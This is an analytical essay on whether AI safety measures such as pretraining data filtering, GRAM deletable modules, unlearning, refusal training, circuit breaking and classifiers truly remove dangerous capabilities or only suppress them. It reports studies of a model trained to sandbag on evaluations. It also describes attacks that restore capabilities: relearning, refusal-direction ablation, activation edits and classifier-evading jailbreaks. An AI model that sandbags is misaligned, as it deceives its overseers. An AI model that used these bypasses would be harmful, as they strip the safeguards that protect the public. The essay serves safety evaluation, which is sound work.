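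Enough training can give almost any network almost any capability, even a network whose weights start out random. If every possible retraining counted against a model, no model could be inherently safe against anything, and the term would be useless for AI. Using the term therefore requires some limit on how much a model can change and still count as the same model.

But fine-tuning away a model's refusals also produces a different model, in exactly the same sense. If new weights mean a new model, then refusal training is as inherently safe as the absence of a capability, because the original weights would have gone on refusing. The reply therefore cannot explain what is special about never having learned a capability.

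It also makes the attacker's contribution look larger than it is, since almost everything that makes the attacked models useful to an attacker came from the developer. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data, and the fine-tuning that restored the largest protein model used about 0.4%. Both are far below the 10% of extra training that Buhl and colleagues thought a single safety case might cover, so by that standard the attacked models still count as the same models.

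The comparison with a building is also imperfect, because what an attacker adds to a model can permanently change it. If a saboteur carries petrol into a plant made entirely of concrete and steel, only the petrol burns, and the concrete is no more combustible afterwards. A model that learns from an attacker's material keeps the new capability, and the attacker can copy the new weights and pass them on. This is possible because the model can still learn from text, a general ability that filtering is designed to leave intact.

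The reply that changing a model's weights makes it a new model does not cover information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions from an abstract without any change to their weights. A defender could instead make the narrower claim that the model adds no dangerous knowledge of its own. *Deep Ignorance* notes that someone who already has the abstract could simply read it. This is a fair point about a chatbot that answers single questions. It is less convincing for a system that can search for hundreds of papers, connect them and plan the next step, because the user then gains from the model's work even if all of the facts came from elsewhere.

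The 1988 Västerås draft would be easier to meet because it required safety only while the original configuration stayed the same. A company that keeps the weights private and blocks fine-tuning and outside documents on the subject could argue that the absence of a capability meets this requirement. The argument depends on those restrictions as well as on what was left out of the model's training data, and it no longer holds once the company publishes the weights.

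## Capabilities learned and then removed

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data withholds it from every user, including a vaccine laboratory with good reason to ask about viruses. To offer versions with and without virology, a developer would have to pretrain the model twice. It is cheaper to train one model on the subject and remove the knowledge afterwards. The developer can steer the knowledge into a separate part of the network during pretraining and later delete that part, or can apply unlearning to an ordinary finished model. People call both methods removal, but they leave different things behind in the weights.

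### A module for each subject

GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, modifies the standard design for language models, the transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers, and part of each layer is a block of artificial neurons known as a multilayer perceptron. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer then adds their outputs together:

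h_out = E₀(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

Here h_in is the input to the blocks and h_out is their combined output. E₀ is the core's calculation, and E₁, E₂ and so on are the added blocks' calculations. Each m is 1 when its block is on and 0 when it is off. A subject's module consists of its blocks in all the layers.

The modules specialise because of the way training treats them. The network processes text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights. In GRAM, the subject of the batch determines which weights the algorithm may adjust:

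- For a batch of general text, it adjusts the core. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
- For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The algorithm always adjusts the module, but it adjusts the core only some of the time. The other modules stay off.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest of the network.

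Developers can set how often a model's core, its general-purpose weights, learns from sensitive text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a short account of the same research, describes these weights as frozen on such text. In the main experiment they still learned from about half of it, because a complete freeze makes the model worse at predicting general text. This was measured with a compute ratio, the share of a reference model's training after which the reference predicted the same text equally well. On a small test model, the ratio on general text was 0.90 when the core never learned from sensitive text and 0.97 when it always did. But when the core always learned from sensitive text, deleting the modules achieved almost nothing, because a little fine-tuning brought the ratio on the forgotten subjects up to 0.97, compared with 0.78 under a complete freeze.

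GRAM combines earlier approaches. DEMix, a design from 2022, gave each subject its own module but had no shared core, so every module had to learn basic language separately. In 2024 Alex Cloud, who also worked on GRAM, and colleagues described gradient routing, in which the type of data determines which weights a training step may change. In 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues used gradient routing to confine knowledge that they wanted to remove from language models.

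### How GRAM compares with filtering

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a model with 26 million parameters, using two million children's stories sorted by topic. One prompt was about a boy who wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

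GRAM's compute ratio averaged 0.77 over the forgotten topics, compared with 0.78 for separate models trained on filtered data. The separation weakened somewhat with more modules. After fine-tuning, the ratio on forgotten topics was about 0.71 with four modules and 0.84 with 20.

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens and a module of 49 million parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one subject each.

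With its modules removed, the GRAM model predicted text on the missing subjects about as badly as the filtered models, which served as the control. It predicted general text nearly as well as a model trained on everything. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from each missing subject, GRAM resisted relearning the subjects about as well as the filtered models did. GRAM achieved these results with one training run instead of five, and its four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects.

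The control was imperfect because Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source. They counted only papers from a biomedical archive as virology, but the web pages in the general text presumably contained some virology too, and all the models would have learned from those pages.

A simpler method did equally well in this test. The researchers trained a core on general text only, froze it, and then taught each sensitive subject to a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The core never learned from the sensitive papers, so removing the adapters leaves a filtered model. GRAM's advantage is that its performance stayed the same with all its modules on at once, whereas performance with all the adapters on generally fell.

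#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at each. In larger models, deleting a module removed more knowledge of the corresponding subject, measured by the compute ratio, and fine-tuning restored less of it. They suspect that most of what a small model gains from virology papers is general language, which it can pick up elsewhere, while a larger model also learns virology.

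Anthropic concludes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as models grew larger. Part of this trend comes from the test's design, because the researchers gave larger models more training data but always gave the attacker 512 sequences. By Anthropic's figures, the attacker's text amounted to over a fifth of the smallest model's training data on a subject and about 0.2% of the largest's. The researchers have not measured how much text would restore the largest model's knowledge of the subject. They also trained the models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters only once each, so chance could have affected those results.

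#### Missing labels

Nobody has labelled every document in a real training set by subject. To see how much this matters, Roland and colleagues trained models of 400 million parameters with labels on only half of the text. When filtering, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned from half of the sensitive papers. Its compute ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM (lower is better). GRAM's general performance was slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the filtered model.

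For unlabelled batches, every module was on and the algorithm adjusted all the weights. The researchers think that once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, similar unlabelled papers mostly change that module too. They call this absorption. They have not tested the explanation directly.

The result is promising for developers with imperfect filters, but the experiment's missing labels were spread across each subject, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like virology. A virology module might also be less likely to absorb those documents.

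#### Limits

All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not how much it would help someone with dangerous intentions. Roland and colleagues also do not know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training might strengthen or erode the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

Some sensitive subjects may overlap so much with ordinary ones that no method, including filtering and modules, can separate them cleanly. The modules also have to exist before pretraining, so a developer who identifies a new hazard afterwards has no module to delete.

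### Deleting a module and switching it off

A deleted virology module and a switched-off one look the same to a user without access, but they differ in what someone needs to restore the capability.

If a company deletes the module before publishing the weights, the published files do not contain the module's 49 million numbers, and an attacker has to teach the subject to the remaining network. The fine-tuning tests measure how well that works. A module that is only switched off is still in the files, with its numbers multiplied by zero. Roland and colleagues gradually raised this multiplier to one, and the capability returned to the level of the unfiltered model without any data or training. The fine-tuning results are therefore irrelevant to a switched-off module, because anyone who can change the multiplier has no reason to fine-tune.

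A hosted model also depends on the outside system that identifies users and sets the switches, and that system has to be right for every request. The company can make it fail-safe in the IAEA's sense by leaving every module off unless an approval arrives, so that if the approval system crashes, even the vaccine laboratory cannot use the virology module. This default does not help if an employee approves the wrong customer or a thief copies the weights.

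Deletion also affects only one copy of the model. If the company publishes the core but keeps the complete model for approved customers, the deleted module still exists on its servers. At two bytes per number, the module in the 800-million-parameter model would take up about 100 megabytes. Someone who stole that file could presumably add it to the published core, which is the network it was trained with, and restore the capability at once. How hard it is to recover the capability therefore depends partly on how well the company guards the file.

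### How RMU and MaxEnt work

Unlearning starts with a finished model that was not trained to keep dangerous knowledge separate. The developer therefore has to change weights that also serve other purposes, and the training objective determines the kind of change.

RMU, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the network's internal values. The developer picks one layer and keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. Training then repeats these steps:

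1. Run a hazardous text through the model and record the values at the chosen layer.
2. Adjust the weights to push these values towards a fixed random direction, which means nothing to the layers that follow.
3. Run an ordinary text through both the model and the original copy.
4. Adjust the weights to keep the model's values close to the copy's.

In symbols, the training minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

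where x_f is the hazardous text, x_r the ordinary text, h the values in the model being changed and h₀ those in the original. The random direction is u, and c sets how far to push. The number α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied the unlearning method RMU to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on hazardous biology and hacking material and did not change on Wikipedia articles. RMU also damaged knowledge that the developer would want to keep. Perplexity rose about a hundredfold on permitted text from the same fields, and accuracy on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security fell by 28%.

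MaxEnt works on the model's output. For each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The spread of these probabilities is their entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Given a virology paper, MaxEnt adjusts the weights to increase the entropy, so that the model's prediction comes closer to a blind guess among about 50,000 tokens. Given text the developer wants to keep, it trains the model to predict the next token as usual. Roland and colleagues ran this for 2,000 steps for each combination of subjects and tuned the balance between the two goals automatically.

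Neither objective measures whether the knowledge is gone. Scrambled values at one layer satisfy RMU's objective, even if the other layers keep all the knowledge they had. MaxEnt rewards only flat predictions. Training changes the weights only as far as the objective requires, and blocking access to knowledge probably takes a smaller change than erasing it.

### What fine-tuning brings back

On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues could compare MaxEnt directly with filtering and GRAM. They fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short sequences from each forgotten topic.

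| Method | Compute ratio on forgotten topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, module off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtered models also improved, because fine-tuning taught them something about the missing topics. After fine-tuning, the MaxEnt model performed almost the same as a model that had never undergone unlearning. At 800 million parameters, MaxEnt looked more effective at first, with a low ratio on the unlearned topics, but fine-tuning mostly reversed that too.

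Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B after the unlearning method RMU had cut its accuracy on hazardous questions by 48%. They fine-tuned the model five times over on 50 hazardous documents. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, and by 30 points when the unlearning had used a variant called Adaptive-RMU. The model's accuracy before unlearning must have been about 56% to 61%, because methods that reduced it to guessing, which scores 25%, had cut its accuracy by 55% to 59%. On that estimate, RMU had removed 27 to 29 points, and fine-tuning on 50 documents restored nearly all of them.

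The experiment had no control model that had never seen the hazardous material. But the same fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in three models that unlearning had barely altered and that therefore still had the knowledge. This suggests that training on the documents did not simply give models a trick for answering the questions, or at least not one that helped models that still had the knowledge.

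A few removal methods seemed to resist the attack. After gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a text less likely, the model regained almost nothing. But gradient ascent had also ruined the model, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia articles about a thousandfold. A broken model can pass a relearning test, so testers also have to check that the model still works.

#### Recovery from harmless data

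In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on text that does not contain the answers. This largely rules out the objection that the attacker taught the model something, which one can still raise when the attacker uses 50 hazardous documents. They started with a Llama model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors, and used gradient ascent and two other methods to make it forget ten of them, after which it could no longer give those authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on similarly worded questions asking for the full names of other authors.

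The forgotten names came back, and they must have been in the weights all along, because nobody can work out one author's invented name from the names of others. Questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, were less effective at bringing the names back, even though the questions included them. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar wording matters more than a similar topic. Rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to bring back. The researchers did not test RMU or MaxEnt.

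One possible explanation, from *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), is that unlearning disables a pathway the network uses to retrieve many facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. Fine-tuning on a few facts would then reopen the pathway for all of them. In the paper's experiments, the measured accessibility of the forgotten knowledge before an attack predicted how quickly a model would recover, but not which facts would return.

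#### Weak attacks

The result of a relearning test depends heavily on its settings, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, while another ruined all of them. Setting the learning rate too low also recovered nothing, and setting it too high also ruined the models. Some models looked robust until the attacker had examples of the forgotten material, and then most of it came back.

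With enough passes through the data, models recovered the knowledge under every removal method in that paper. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because enough training on the forgotten text would also teach the knowledge to a control model.

#### Traces inside the network

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for remnants without fine-tuning the model. They trained a very small transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, to memorise nine secret sentences. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal values, to distinguish sentences the network had memorised from similar ones it had not. To check that the probe was not just recognising particular words, they tested it on a sentence they had left out of the fitting.

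One method, MEMIT, edits the weights that store an association. It cut the probability of the network completing a secret from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still classified every sentence correctly. Training the network to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets was just as effective at stopping it from completing them. The probe's accuracy was then 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the network being imitated, so the two networks still differed internally even though they behaved alike.

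A probe that recognises memorised text does not prove that anyone can extract it, and Rupa and Andy suggest combining probes with extraction tests. They found that one intervention, setting the network's stored values for the secret's tokens to zero, defeated both the probe and recall. Like deleting a module, this removes something from the network. The model uses only 43 different characters, so the intervention presumably also harms other text that contains the same ones.

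### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Since the remnants are in the old weights, a developer can try replacing those weights through distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned virology, its outputs on the subject are useless and the student has nothing to copy. If the student also starts from random weights, it has no old knowledge to uncover.

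*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this idea and found that such students learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted capabilities. The result depended on the starting weights. When the researchers took a network that already had an unwanted capability and trained it to imitate one that had never had it, a few steps of fine-tuning restored the capability. This agrees with the traces that Rupa and Andy found, since their student also seems to have started with the secrets in its weights.

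Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the researchers developed a version that takes less, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). They apply an ordinary unlearning method, copy the resulting model and add random noise to the copy's weights. They then train the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged one. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves more to relearn, so the developer can use more computing to get more robustness.

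At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted fine-tuning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining would take, in addition to the original training, so the total is well over one and a half training runs. But UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That would be 55 million tokens in a training set of 550 billion, the size *Deep Ignorance* used.

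The experiments mainly used artificial language and arithmetic tasks, but UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The extra cost for them could be small, because they would only have to add an unlearning step before distillation.

### Which methods behave as removal

A method effectively removes a capability if fine-tuning the resulting model recovers no more of it than fine-tuning a control that never learned the material. GRAM with a deleted module and UNDO at its strongest setting both meet this test. In both cases, the developer discards or overwrites the weights that held the knowledge. When an unlearned model is distilled into a randomly initialized network, the capability is arguably absent rather than removed, because the student network never acquired it.

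RMU and MaxEnt do not qualify as removal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 50 documents restored the knowledge that RMU had supposedly removed, and the MaxEnt model recovered far more than the filtered control. Both methods are therefore graded as suppressing a capability, whatever the developer calls it, even though the change is inside the weights and needs no outside help.

This judgement covers the methods as people usually apply them, and newer versions do better. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage of training after RMU, which reduces how much of the removed capability returns after harmful or harmless fine-tuning but slightly lowers general ability. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the training algorithm to update each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Throughout the relearning test, a model trained with this change and negative preference optimisation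 stayed close to a control that had never seen the forgotten data.

That is the strongest evidence here that unlearning an ordinary model, without deleting part of it or starting a new one, might amount to removal. It is not yet enough, because the attacker had only a tenth of the forgotten data and the test measured only whether the model could complete answers from their opening words, not whether it could use the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues found no method that achieved true forgetting in the families they reviewed, so a method that appears to be an exception needs testing by people who did not develop it.

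The methods that do qualify have not been tested against strong attacks either. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens on each subject. The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues did not test a model with a deleted module against an attack that large.

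## Capabilities that remain but are suppressed

Companies that host their own models mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to keep the model from sharing it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that neither measure changes the knowledge stored in the model. Circuit breaking, a less common method, disrupts the network's processing of harmful material.

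### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The request itself then triggers the refusal, unless later training removes the learned behaviour.

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps inside the network. Researchers can see this by comparing the network's internal values on harmful and harmless prompts:

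v = mean of h(harmful prompts) − mean of h(harmless prompts)

Here h is the list of values at one layer and one position in the text, and v is a direction in the space of such values. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated two such directions from 300 prompts of each kind. The direction at the last token of the user's request tracks whether the network detects harm, and the one slightly later, just before the answer begins, tracks whether it will refuse. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two are nearly at right angles, so either signal can be strong while the other is weak.

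Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, exploit this gap. Chua and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks and found that asking the model to play a character weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewording the request weakened the harm signal instead, and disguising it as a programming task weakened both. The harm signal reappeared after the model started answering, too late to change the course of the answer.

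In the network, one process detects the harm and another acts on it, and an attacker can interfere with either. Refusal is therefore less like a check valve than it first seems, because the pressure that indicates a problem in a check valve also closes it.

Chua and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models so that the two signals rise together. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both main models. But they assumed an attacker who can only send prompts, so the result does not show how well the method would work against someone who has the weights.

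Someone who can edit a network's internal values can turn off its refusals without training it. Chua and colleagues describe earlier work by Andy Arditi and others, who removed the refusal direction from a network's internal values. The model stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Finding the direction required only some example prompts.

Fine-tuning can also suppress a capability without removing it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that stay intact, which would explain why harmful fine-tuning works so efficiently. The survey also covers representation noising, which tries to remove useful information about harmful tasks from the network's inner layers. This method goes deeper than refusal training, but it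 protects less well when the attacker's data contain a high share of harmful examples.

Under the 1991 rule, refusal training is passive because it depends on nothing outside the weights, and it qualifies without the concessions that the IAEA makes for category D. Yet anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove it for very little money.

### Circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* describes circuit breaking as training small add-ons (low-rank adapters) at several layers of the network. The adapters are meant to leave the network's internal values unchanged on harmless text, but push them at right angles to the original ones on harmful text, so that later layers can no longer use them. The unlearning method RMU pushes the values towards a fixed random direction, whereas circuit breaking only requires the new values to be unlike the old.

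The adapters respond to harmful text and scramble its processing at every token. This repetition makes circuit breaking harder to bypass than a simple lock.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained eleven models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They measured how the models' internal values differed with and without the password, then set a few of those values to the levels they had with it. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy without the password or any change to the weights. When they added circuit breaking to a locked model, the same intervention recovered nothing, because later layers scrambled the corrected values again. Fine-tuning that model recovered at most 19%.

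The capability remained, however. With the password, the circuit-broken model scored within four percentage points of its original ceiling, and removing the adapter restored the plain lock. An attacker therefore needs no fine-tuning if the developer publishes the adapter as a separate file or has already published the weights without it.

If the developer merges the adapter into the weights, the attacker has to undo its effect some other way. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles was enough, which is hard to reconcile with the 19% that Le and colleagues report. Their models had a password lock as well as circuit breaking to undo, which may explain some of the difference, but the length of the fine-tuning may explain more of it.

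Measured recovery also depends on the type of test. Le and colleagues repeated their intervention on a circuit-broken model that another group had released. The intervention recovered 89% of the hidden capability when measured by which answer letter the model preferred. But when the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%. A multiple-choice test can therefore exaggerate what an attacker would gain, because an attacker can't follow incoherent instructions.

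Circuit breaking is passive for the same reasons as refusal training. Its only possible advantage over refusal training is that it may take more effort to defeat, which the categories don't measure.

### Classifiers around the model

An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two ways around it. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless material, or have the model answer in coded terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

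An attacker who uses disguises of this kind gets less accurate answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The version they consider ready for production, which they tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, has two stages. A linear probe first calculates a weighted sum of the model's own internal values. The model has computed these values anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can monitor every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

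z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and a high enough score blocks the answer. The researchers ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it act on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Outside participants tested robustness by trying to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

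| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no strategy worked on all eight questions.

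The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. But people build on their own earlier attempts, so the attempts are not really independent, and this makes the comparison even weaker.

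The participants were also not the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal strategies against the two-stage system without the probe. A state or a well-funded group could presumably do the same, so the figures in the table are best read as evidence about skilled individuals.

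These results cannot be compared directly with those for refusal training because the attacks and scoring differ. But Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic research in which a guarded system's robustness depended more on its classifiers than on which model they guarded. On a hosted service, the classifiers therefore probably provide more protection than the model's own refusals.

None of this protection comes with downloaded weights. Even the probe, which reads the protected model's internal values, is a separate set of numbers that anyone running the weights can leave out.

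### Checking a classifier against category D

A classifier that triggers a block resembles control rods that fall when trip logic releases them. In both cases, something separate from the protective action detects the problem and starts that action. The rods meet the IAEA's conditions for category D, but whether a classifier does depends on how the company builds the service.

The system must run on stored energy, as it does with the raised rods. A service can imitate this by releasing text only while the classifier approves it, so that a crash leaves the rest of the answer unsent. If the service instead sends everything unless the classifier intervenes, blocking depends on the classifier running at that moment, and the service doesn't meet this condition.

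Active components may only be controls, instruments and valves, and a valve that starts the system must be single-action. The classifier measures and decides, so it can count as an instrument, although clever wording can fool it, unlike a pressure gauge. The block is single-action within one answer, because one flag stops the rest of the answer. But the user can immediately try again in a new conversation. The comparison therefore holds for a single answer but not for a long attack, in which the same safeguard has to work thousands of times.

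Nobody may start the system by hand. An automatic block satisfies this, while staff who read flagged conversations and close accounts do not.

An automatic classifier that blocks by default fits category D fairly well, at least for a single answer. One that lets text through by default is an active system. The classifier's signal can count as external even though the classifier is part of the service. Trip logic is likewise part of the plant, but it puts the control rods in category D because it lies outside the rods.

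Either way, the classifier ranks below refusal training on passivity, although it is probably harder to defeat while the company controls the service.

### Why a suppressed capability can look absent

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. The researchers trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the rest, and kept the compressing half fixed.

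Each output of this network is

output = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score calculated from the four numbers and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that s is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is not. With a bias of −1, the output is zero in both cases, and the network appears to know nothing about B. With a bias of zero, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1. The score distinguished the two cases all along.

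The experiment had a similar result. The score was how often a random input containing B produced a higher output than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Across 100 networks in which B shared its internal direction with another feature, the average score after suppression was 0.505. Restoring the bias for B, one of 144 adjustable numbers, raised the average to 0.815.

A bigger output alone does not show recovery. Another intervention also increased the network's output for B, but mostly on inputs that did not contain B, and the measure fell to 0.159. Tests on language models have the same problem when they count answers without checking whether the answers are correct.

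Restoring the bias no longer repaired the output when training could also change the compressing half. With both halves learning at the same rate, the repair gave 0.501, and a simple probe of the four numbers did little better than guessing, though more flexible predictors still found traces of the feature. Whether training hides a feature or erodes it can therefore depend on which weights training can change. We can't infer how refusal training works in a model with billions of parameters from a network with 144, but the small network does show that a small change can be enough to suppress an output.

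A language model can similarly retain a capability that is suppressed. In one of the password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested, the crucial internal value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised this value, accuracy stayed flat at first, then rose steeply around +31. A tester who raised it only to zero would have seen little improvement and might have concluded that the capability was missing. In the largest model, setting such values to zero recovered only 6% of the lost accuracy, compared with 94% when they were set to their unlocked levels.

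Researchers have also looked for signs of hidden knowledge without attacking the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model twice, once naming a subject and once with the name replaced by an anonymous term, and subtracted one set of internal values from the other. Across many questions, these differences should point in much the same direction if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it does not.

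One of their measures is the squared distance between two such directions, each scaled to length one:

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 for identical directions and 2 for directions at right angles. Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about invented authors. On average, the distances for the invented authors were larger by 1.2. The measure separated the two subjects in all ten language models they tested.

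Predicting whether knowledge will come back after unlearning is harder. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the knowledge. Attacks that put examples in the prompt recovered less from models with more scattered directions, with a rank correlation of −0.51. The success of other attacks correlated with other measures, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. The researchers call their measures highly accurate predictors of some aspects of robustness, which overstates a correlation of that size.

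The experiments targeted Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare for removal, all of which appear constantly in training data. A narrow laboratory technique might leave a fainter pattern. The method requires few resources, so a developer could use it to decide which models to attack first, but scattered directions would not justify skipping the relearning test.

### Underperformance that nobody designed

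A model that sandbags also has a capability it does not show, but no developer intended this, so sandbagging is not a designed inability and gets no grade. Nobody has specified what triggers it or what keeps it in place, and it could stop as soon as testing ends.

Sandbagging still matters for grading because it can make a designed inability look stronger than it is. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a hint and 4% with one. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have recognised the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Sandbagging would be much harder to detect in a model that lowered its score only to 25%.

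Setting the right internal values recovered 99% of this gap. But the method failed in three of four cases when the researchers trained models to sandbag in freely written answers. A detector fitted to one kind of sandbagging also did no better than chance on another. It is unknown whether either result would carry over to sandbagging that arises without anyone training for it.

### Refusal as evidence of an intrinsic limit

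A safety case can blur the difference between a model that cannot do something and one that refuses to. Lee and colleagues divide claims about limited capability into control-based ones, where the limit comes from design choices around the model, such as cutting off its network access, and intrinsic ones, where it comes from inside the model. Refusal counts as intrinsic if training produced it and as control-based if a filter or other wrapper enforces it.

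This is a sensible division by location, and it is close to a test of whether a protection is self-contained. But Lee and colleagues also define intrinsic properties as ones that "make unsafe actions inherently infeasible", which is a claim about how strong the protection is. In their example of an intrinsic argument, the claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the support is that safety training enforces refusal "across tested scenarios".

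The second statement does not support the first. Removing the refusal direction modifies the model, and the modified model answers. No number of tests on the unmodified model can rule this out. Lee and colleagues classify the reasoning in intrinsic arguments as deductive, though elsewhere they add that such arguments also need empirical evidence, including red-team attacks. Their examples are brief illustrations, and they say their categories overlap. Even so, a developer who copied this example into a real safety case would claim far more than the evidence shows.

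The intrinsic class also includes limits on what a model knows. A model that never learned virology and one that declines to discuss it could therefore support the same type of claim, although an attacker would have to teach the first model virology and would only have to bypass the second model's refusals.

Refusal fits their example of a control argument much better. In that argument, the system could cause serious harm but restrictions stop it, provided that nobody steals the weights or modifies the system to get around the restrictions. Refusal training depends on the same conditions.

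Whether refusal is classified as a control or an intrinsic limit changes what the developer has to prove. If it is classified as a control, the safety case needs evidence that the weights are secure and that users cannot fine-tune the refusals away, and the case no longer holds once the developer publishes the weights. If it is classified as an intrinsic limit, a high refusal rate may seem sufficient, and the case appears to hold even after publication. A reviewer can expose this error by asking for the refusal rate after someone has fine-tuned the model to comply.

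## Grading three example systems by two measures

This section grades three hypothetical systems by two measures, self-containment and recovery cost. Each resembles something researchers or companies have built. In all three cases, the hazard is detailed practical help with making a dangerous virus.

- **The filtered model.** Anyone can download the weights of this general language model. Its developer filtered texts on dangerous viruses out of the training data.
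- **The module service.** A company hosts this model, which has a virology module like those in GRAM. The module is on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else.
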